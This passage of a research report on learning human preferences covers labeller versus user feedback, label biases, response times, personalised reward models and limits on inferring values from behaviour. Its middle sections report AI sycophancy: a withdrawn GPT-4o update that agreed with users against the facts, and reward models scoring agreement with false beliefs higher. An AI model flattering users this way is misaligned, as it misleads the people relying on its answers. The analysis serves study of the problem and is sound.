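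OpenAI could not easily have used its training data to tell these cases apart, because most comparisons had been labelled by only one contractor each. Labellers can also agree with each other without agreeing with users. If every labeller wrongly assumed that lake lovers disliked cities, they would agree perfectly about the holiday lists.

The same caution applies to AI systems that replace human labellers. In *TaP* (2025), people who could choose either answer or a tie agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time on 300 prompts. AI annotators agreed with people at a similar rate, reaching 90 percent in one case, and agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time. They were therefore consistent substitutes for the people in that study, but this doesn't show that they can identify what an individual user wants. In the study of personal facts, AI judges and people differed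 widely on a question of that kind.

### What people choose without instructions

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, removed two differences between labellers and users. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and received no guidelines on what counted as a good answer. Up to four of 21 language models responded to each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a ranking, these ratings could show whether four answers were all good or all bad.

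The models ranked differently in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some smaller open models did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because PRISM's prompts were more often about values and controversies, and its participants were more varied and had different incentives. The comparison doesn't separate these possible causes, so it can't show that the lack of instructions changed people's choices.

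Participants scored answers lower for refusals and, to a lesser extent, for disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." An instructed labeller might reward either for being harmless or humble. However, all the features in the analysis, including length and formatting, together explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues also found that participants' preferences still differed when they had asked nearly identical things, such as whether God exists. In the US sample, participants picked the most popular model at most 45 percent of the time when it was on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, but 45 percent understates the model's popularity, because it usually had three rivals. If the rivals were as attractive as each other and choices followed the logit model, a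 model picked 45 percent of the time from four options would be picked about 71 percent of the time from two.

Who the raters are affects which model wins. Kirk and colleagues simulated having 100 people choose a model for the whole US population. Women and non-binary people tended to be worse off when the 100 were randomly drawn men than when they were a representative sample. So even when raters choose for themselves, the result can leave people whose choices are missing from the data worse off.

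PRISM's participants were still not ordinary users. They earned £9 an hour, had to continue each conversation for at least two turns, and often discussed values or controversies because the researchers had asked them to. They chose by their own standards, but they had come to complete a study rather than to get an answer they needed.

The answers offered can also hide differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked the best of four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, such as traditional, secular and balanced ones. People's choices varied widely within every country.

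The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, a position that matched only 41 percent of people's scores. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one 15 percent of the time on average.

A religious labeller who wants comfort after a death might see four secular answers. The labeller has to choose one, and that label looks the same as one from someone who prefers secular comfort. Hiring more varied labellers would not reveal the difference unless the answers varied too.

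Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. It falls between ordinary labelling and ordinary use, since the researchers supplied some of the opening prompts but the annotators wrote the others and all later prompts. For 44 percent of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in their own words. One said they chose an answer for "its measured advice". Such explanations can help show whether an annotator rejected an answer for its tone, its content or an error, which the choice alone cannot show.

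### Learning from users' own feedback

Users know what they meant to ask, and often know more about the subject than a hired labeller does. For these reasons, *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues for learning from the comparisons that people make while using a chatbot. But some users click without reading, so the paper proposes showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and tracking each user's choices over time. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones may choose each about equally often.

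Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 80 percent of the time, careless users pick it 50 percent of the time, and half of all users are careless. Someone who picks each model five times in ten comparisons then has a 90 percent chance of being careless. But an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers on half of all questions would produce the same record. This calculation assumes that attentive users mostly agree about which model is better. When they don't, it misclassifies attentive users with unusual tastes as careless.

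Many chatbots ask only for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. This is better evidence than a comparison of whether someone liked the answer. But users can ignore the buttons, so the feedback comes only from those who choose to give it. They may also give it before they can tell whether the answer was any good. For example, someone may approve of a travel plan and later find that one of its trains doesn't exist.

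Feedback given at first reading can also favour flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users even when this conflicted with the facts or with sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an account by OpenAI that attributes such a decline in behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. Users who give this feedback are choosing for themselves, but they have not yet experienced the consequences of their choice.

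Users may also want things that are bad for them in the long run. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. Consumers make such choices too, so this limits how well any choice measures what is good for someone.

### How labels can produce sycophancy

Hired labellers can cause the same problem. Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The earlier formula for the odds between two answers then extends to the two groups:

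odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × E[exp(r/β) | answer agrees] / E[exp(r/β) | answer corrects]

As before, r is an answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Each E is an average over the original model's answers of one kind, agreeing or correcting. Training therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have the higher average of exp(r/β), and reduces it if correcting answers do.

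A slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose all agreeing answers are equally good, all correcting answers are equally good, and labellers prefer agreement 55 percent of the time. The reward gap is then 0.20, and with a β of 0.1 the odds of agreeing become 7.4 times as high. A chatbot that had agreed with false beliefs 20 percent of the time would now do so 65 percent of the time. If labellers had preferred correction by the same margin, the figure would have fallen to 3 percent.

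Shapira and colleagues also work out which bias in the labels produces the reward gap. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' choices correctly, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting answers exactly when the average log-odds of labellers preferring them is above zero. An agreeing answer can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60 percent of the time, but to the tenth, which is excellent, only 1 percent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, yet its reward is 0.09 below the average for the corrections.

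To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

The gaps also predicted what happened when a chatbot generated several answers and returned the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

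Labellers might favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief because they share it. Some may also know the belief is wrong but prefer an answer that seems more supportive. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

The second reason may involve the same kind of inference as the holiday example. A labeller who reads "I think the answer is Sydney" may assume that the user would dislike hearing that it is Canberra. But the user has expressed a belief, not a wish to have it confirmed, and may well be glad of a correction. The experiments also leave open whether labellers reason this way.

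If shared beliefs are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because any misconceptions behind the prompt will also affect the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. In *Preference Data*, Lambert asks a similar question about whether the two roles should be separate, and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it. Lambert also notes that it is difficult to hand the comparison to someone else in a long conversation, because the person writing the next message has to react to the previous answer at once.

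The conjecture complicates the case for users' own feedback. Users don't have to guess what they want, as a separate labeller would, but they are the least able to notice their own mistakes, which a labeller is less likely to share. Having one person judge both whether an answer suits the user and whether it is true gives up one of these advantages.

### Which data suit which question

Instructed labellers with relevant knowledge are a better source of judgments about correctness and safety than users. They can check facts that a user does not know and consider harm to people outside the conversation. Their labels should record which rule a rejected answer broke, so that a developer does not mistake the rejection for a matter of taste.

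Users are the better source on tone, level of detail and whether an answer addressed what they meant. Their choices are most informative when the answers differ in substance and users can say that both are good or both are bad. To learn how broad a person's tastes are, a developer needs many choices by the same person. Community Alignment is more useful for this than PRISM because its typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

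Neither a labeller's choice nor a user's immediate rating is a good guide to whether an answer helped in the end, because the labeller never finds out and the user does not know yet. For travel advice, the best time to ask the user is after the trip.

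## Data and methods that reduce dependence on the prior

After the traveller books the lake, an adviser who wants to know whether they like cities can offer a city next. Suppose the traveller can choose between a week in a city and an alternative worth 0.5, halfway between the rewards of a liked and an unliked destination. With the sensitivity of 2 from the earlier example, a traveller who likes cities accepts the city 73 percent of the time, and one who doesn't accepts it 27 percent of the time.

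| Probability that the traveller | Broad prior | Narrow prior | Exclusive prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both, after the lake booking | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Likes both, after also accepting the city | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Likes cities, after the lake booking | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Likes cities, after also accepting the city | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Likes cities, after declining the city | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

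The lake booking did not change the probability of "both" under any prior, but accepting the city raises it under two of them. The exclusive prior gives "both" a probability of zero, which no data can raise, so an observer with that prior can only suspect that the lake booking was a slip by someone who likes only cities.

The offer also separates travellers who like both destinations from those who like neither. Choices between the lake and the city cannot do this, however many there are. Each acceptance multiplies by about 2.7 the odds that a traveller likes both rather than neither.

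The observer needs to know what the alternative is worth, because giving up a better alternative is stronger evidence. Acceptance raises the narrow observer's probability of "both" from 0.10 to 0.24 if the alternative is worth 0.9, but only to 0.16 if it is worth 0.1.

### Richer questions and what they cost labellers

Adding "both good" and "both bad" buttons to a labelling tool can help reveal the level of the rewards, because the buttons separate labellers who like both answers from those who like neither.

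A plain tie button gives evidence about the size of the gap instead. In one common model, a labeller calls a tie when the difference between the answers, including the random disturbance, is smaller than a threshold t. If the reward gap is d, the first answer wins with probability σ(d − t), the second wins with probability σ(−d − t), and the rest are ties. For the earlier example with 60 percent ties, this model fits the votes exactly with a gap of 0.67 and a threshold of 1.52. That gap lies between the 1.10 from dropping the ties and the 0.41 from counting them as half wins. Recording ties therefore reduces the dependence on assumptions but does not remove it.

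Ratings can show both how good a labeller thinks an answer is and how strongly they prefer it to another, but one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Collecting comparisons as well helps, because the analyst can check how large a rating difference has to be before a given labeller reliably picks the higher-rated answer.

Second choices are evidence about which options the same people tend to like. In the bus example, everyone whose first choice is company A's red bus would name company B's red bus second, whereas the logit model predicts that only half would. When the lake, the cabin and the city are equally popular, the share of people who name the cabin second after putting the lake first is 75 percent if the correlation between lake and cabin rewards is 0.8, 50 percent if it is zero, and 36 percent if it is −0.8. As the proof described earlier shows, best-of-three choices combined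 with pairwise choices contain the same information, but a second choice gives each person's full ranking of three options directly.

| Question | What it helps to identify | Extra work for the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or decline | Whether an option beats a stated alternative | One more decision per option, and a clear idea of the alternative |
| "Both good" or "both bad" | The level of the rewards | No extra reading, but a steady standard of what is good |
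| Tie | Whether the gap is small | Almost none |
| Rating beside a comparison | Level and strength | One rating per answer, on a scale the labeller must use consistently |
| Best of three | Correlations between likings | A third answer to read, about half as much reading again |
| Second choice among three | Correlations, from each person's full ranking | The third answer, plus a second decision |

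A hired labeller's choice to accept or decline is also less informative than a traveller's, because the traveller gives up a real alternative, while the labeller has to imagine whether a customer would rather have no answer at all.

### Differences that labellers miss

A nearly even vote can mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that labellers failed to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

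log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward gap the labeller would perceive after thinking the comparison through, β is how much attention the labeller gives it, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. A 55/45 vote has log-odds of about 0.2. If η is zero, that vote could come from a gap of 0.2 with attention of 1, or a gap of 4 with attention of 0.05. In the second case, one answer may be fluent but seriously misleading.

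Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate rewards, attention levels and defaults. An analyst can propose any rewards and attention levels, and some set of defaults will reproduce the votes exactly. Assuming there are no defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that rank each pair as the majority did will then fit the votes, given the right attention level for each pair. Collecting more votes or using a larger reward model does not solve this problem.

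Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose we know that the gap between two answers is 1, but not which one is better. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better answer with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right in every comparison. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and A to C 60 percent of the time, but the difference between B and C is easy to see, so they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time. A's average share is then 60 percent and B's is 64 percent, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B the highest reward. The model again ranks answers by Borda count, but here the labellers all agree about what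 is good.

Xing looked for signs of such distortion in 57,477 comparisons of language models on Chatbot Arena. If one reward per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Xing dropped the ties (31 percent of the votes) and the pairs of models that were rarely compared, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The share of the log-odds that no single set of rewards could explain was 4.2 percent, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in data simulated from the best Bradley–Terry fit (p = 0.008).

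The misfit is statistically clear but small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, since pooling people with different tastes or different kinds of prompts can produce the same pattern.

### Response times

Recording how long a person takes to choose can supply some of the information missing from the choice itself. A single forced choice cannot reveal the size of the reward gap between the options, but decision time can depend on that gap.

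Suppose people decide slowly 60 percent of the time when they like both destinations equally, and 30 percent of the time when they like only one, regardless of which they pick. Learning that a lake booking was slow then raises the probability that the person likes both from 0.60 to 0.75 under the broad prior and from 0.10 to 0.18 under the narrow one. But someone who dislikes both destinations may hesitate just as long, so timing does not replace an accept-or-decline question.

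Xing measured how informative response times can be, using an existing data set from a perceptual task. The 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the gap between the two bars' distances from the target was known. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

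That is still little information per judgment, and judging angles is simpler than comparing two long answers. A labeller may be slow because the answers are close, but also because an answer is long or something interrupted the work. Participants also differed sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to the same gap, which suggests that an analyst should compare each person's times with their own average.

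People can use response times to infer others' preferences. In a laboratory study reported in the conference abstract *It's not all about choices*, 46 participants watched other people divide money between themselves and someone else. The researchers showed or hid the choices and the response times in every combination. Participants who saw only the response times still learned how the others valued different divisions, but they learned much less than an ideal Bayesian observer would have. They came close to that ideal when they could see the choices.

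### Learning the prior from many people

An analyst can also estimate how common each kind of taste is, instead of assuming it. Suppose each of 1,000 travellers chooses between the lake and the city twice. Travellers who like both book one of each half the time, and those who like only one do so 21 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the population like both, about 38 percent of the travellers will book one of each. If only 10 percent like both, about 24 percent will. With 1,000 people the analyst can easily tell these two cases apart, and can then apply the estimated share to a new traveller with only one booking.

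Two choices per person are not enough if the sensitivity is unknown. A population in which nobody likes both, but everyone chooses more erratically, with a sensitivity of 1.05, would also have 38 percent booking one of each. Four choices per person begin to separate the two explanations:

| Four bookings by each traveller | 60% like both, sensitivity 2 | Nobody likes both, sensitivity 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
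| All to the same destination | 32% | 31% |
| Three to one and one to the other | 43% | 47% |
| Two to each | 25% | 22% |

The differences are small because the first population mixes steady travellers with evenly divided ones, and on average this mix resembles a population of moderately erratic travellers. To tell the two populations apart, the analyst would need a few thousand people, or more choices from each person.

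Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical because it estimates the population and its members together. Marketing researchers use it with surveys in which each respondent makes perhaps a dozen choices among invented products, often with a "none of these" option that supplies the missing zero point. The usual version of the model draws each person's rewards from a joint normal distribution whose means, variances and correlations are unknown.

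The model relies on the population most for people who have revealed least about themselves. In a simple case where each observation of a person's reward has error variance s² and the reward varies across people with variance τ², the weight on the person's own n observations is

τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

The remaining weight goes to the population average. If s² is 4 and τ² is 1, one observation gets a weight of 0.20, four together get 0.50, and sixteen together get 0.80.

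An analyst can estimate the population's correlations from best-of-three data even without a record of who made each choice, but the number of possible triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. A set of 100 options contains 161,700 triples. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate all the correlations using a number of triples that grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and that no method can do much better.

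A learned prior still contains assumptions. A single normal distribution represents two sharply divided camps poorly, and a prior estimated from students may mislead an observer about pensioners. The analyst must also start with some belief about the correlations, but that belief usually has little influence when the data include thousands of people.

### Personalised reward models

The same idea can give an AI system a different reward function for each user. One common design calculates the reward of answer a to prompt x for user u as

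r(x, a, u) = w₁(u) f₁(x, a) + … + w_K(u) f_K(x, a)

All users share the scoring functions f₁ to f_K, so the developer can learn them from everyone's comparisons. Each user has only K weights of their own. If one function measures length and a user keeps choosing shorter answers, that user's weight on length falls, which lowers the score of every other long answer for that user.

Ten weights are far easier to learn than a separate score for every answer, and a hierarchical prior can supply sensible starting values for a new user. But the design assumes that users differ only in ways the K functions can express. If no function measures humour, the system cannot learn that a user likes jokes, however often they choose funny answers.

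The evidence so far is mixed. MiCRo, the mixture model described earlier, did better than a single reward when given context such as a stated criterion, but modelling correlations barely improved predictions in the sushi, joke and film data. Personalisation seems to help most when users say what they want, or when the system has enough data on their choices.

### Choosing the next question

Since each question takes time, a system should ask the ones that will teach it most. The standard measure is the mutual information between the answer and the unknown rewards:

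information = H(answer) − average H(answer | rewards)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A good question has an answer that the observer cannot predict but that the person's rewards largely determine. Suppose the observer knows that a traveller likes either both destinations or neither, with equal probability. Another choice between the lake and the city would provide 0 bits, because both kinds of traveller choose at random. A choice between the city and an alternative worth 0.5 would provide 0.16 bits.

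The calculation uses the observer's current beliefs, so a confident but mistaken prior leads to poor questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied this problem in robots that first learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug level but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, or even that it should be small.

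The method sorts the features of the task into three groups before the robot asks anything. For features that the demonstrations covered well, the robot keeps what it learned. For relevant features that the demonstrator neglected, it discards the misleading estimate and starts from a flat prior. For features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it uses a prior concentrated near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements, chosen by mutual information, and asks which is better. Most of its questions concern the neglected features because most of its remaining uncertainty is about them.

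Merker and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, with one or two relevant features neglected. After five questions, the arm's movements scored an average of 13.0 percent higher than those from standard active learning, which keeps the original estimates. This average covers 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The average advantage was 11.3 percent after ten questions, and the largest advantage in any single case was 30.8 percent.

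In a comparison of several priors on the same task, one that only pulled the irrelevant features towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full method. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about the neglected features. The full method was less successful when it misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, because it then discarded good information and needed further questions to recover it.

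In a study with 12 people, the researchers also tested the effect of telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. Each participant answered ten questions on each of two tasks for every combination of prior (ordinary or improved) and explanation (given or not). The improved prior and the explanation each led to significantly better rewards, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer with an explanation, but they did not significantly prefer those versions overall.

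The researchers gave participants the goals, such as keeping the mug upright, and told the robot which feature had been neglected. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known goal more efficiently, but not how well the method would discover their own preferences when the robot must also work out what the demonstrations missed.

Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance improved over the first few explained questions and then declined. The robot could learn from the answers how to treat the neglected feature, but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the person's attention as the uncertainty falls, but they have not yet tested this.

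Answering questions was physically much easier than giving further demonstrations by moving the robot's arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate group of 12 people had given the demonstrations in an earlier study.

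### Refitting under several priors

An analyst who cannot ask further questions can fit the same data under several plausible priors and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. After the traveller has booked the lake and accepted the city, the probability that they like lakes is 0.94 under the broad prior, 0.78 under the narrow one and 0.73 under the exclusive one. The probability that they like cities ranges from 0.83 to 0.27 across the same priors, so the analyst can conclude only that the traveller probably likes lakes.

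Often the priors need only lead to the same decision. Suppose a travel adviser would mention a city trip if there is at least a 20 percent chance that the traveller likes cities. All three priors support mentioning it, so the adviser doesn't need to settle which one is right. If the adviser has to pay a deposit and wants a probability of at least 50 percent, only the broad prior supports booking, and it would be worth asking the traveller another question.

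The same check can be done on a reward model by training several versions with different penalties, base models or ways of representing users, then comparing how they rank new answers. This takes more computing time but no extra labelling. Answers on which the versions disagree are good candidates for further comparisons.

The check cannot detect an assumption that all the priors share. All three observers of the traveller start by ruling out people who like neither destination, so their agreement that the traveller likes at least one comes entirely from their priors. The priors being compared should therefore differ in their average levels of liking as well as in their correlations.

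### Separating preferences from errors

All these methods also rely on an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption when the chooser is still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers.

The first case is a person whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can learn which option this person likes best by predicting that the latest choice is the favourite. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is some such person for whom the estimates never become accurate. For example, someone who ends up always choosing thrillers reveals little about whether documentaries were a close second.

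If a person chooses by the logit rule and their own estimates of the rewards become accurate, an observer who knows how sensitive their choices are to reward can recover the differences between rewards from how often they pick each option. The person still sometimes picks the worse option, and these "mistakes" are informative because they become rarer as the gap between the rewards grows.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because each one would produce the same behaviour when paired with some planner.

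The lake booking fits a person who likes lakes and chooses well, a person who hates lakes and reliably chooses badly, and a person who wants nothing and books lakes out of habit. In the logit model, reversing the sign of every reward and of the sensitivity β leaves every probability the same:

σ(β(r(lake) − r(city))) = σ((−β)(−r(lake) + r(city)))

Richer choice data don't help, because the same reversal applies to accept-or-decline offers, second choices and best-of-three choices. Response times may reveal how much two options differ in reward, but not whether the person was trying to gain the reward or avoid it.

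An AI system that acts on the inferred rewards could do very badly. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour but puts the system's shortfall from the best outcome at half or more of the largest possible shortfall.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They argue that this rule favours absurd explanations. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few more instructions produce a planner that follows that behaviour regardless of reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. A few different instructions produce a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that takes the highest immediate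 reward. Both pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also barely changes its length.

The argument that simplicity leads the observer astray also requires the sensible explanation to be noticeably longer than these absurd ones. This step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify which behaviours are errors and how large they are. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for deciding.

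This part of the argument can be challenged, though neither side has a proof. Even if the sensible explanation is complicated, there may be no shorter program that produces the same behaviour. If people act by pursuing preferences imperfectly, a description of that process might be the shortest program, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer because they are built from it. However, the sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes as well as which actions occur, and that may require information the behaviour does not contain.

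The result about reversed signs is harder to avoid, but how much it matters depends on small differences in the explanations' lengths. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the reversed version were ten bits longer, the original would be about 1,000 times as probable. But a program can describe penalties as easily as rewards, and search for the lowest value as easily as the highest, so the correct version is not guaranteed to be shorter.

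Another objection is that the same argument would undermine physics, since a physicist could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions, and that for prediction it doesn't matter which one we use. For preferences it does matter. If two assistants predict the traveller's own bookings perfectly, but one thinks the traveller likes lakes and the other thinks the traveller hates them, only the first will book a trip to a lake.

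Another post, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, acknowledges that the impossibility result seems highly theoretical, since what others want is usually obvious to people. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can agree about one another's preferences only because they share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of what counts as acting reasonably.

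*Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that such an assumption can be very simple, even if the preferences it helps to identify are complicated. Requiring the sensitivity to be positive, as this report's holiday examples do, rules out the traveller who hates lakes and always chooses badly. It does not determine which of a person's many smaller inconsistencies are errors. For that, Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in methods that start by assuming people are nearly rational and then adjust the model of their errors to fit what they do.
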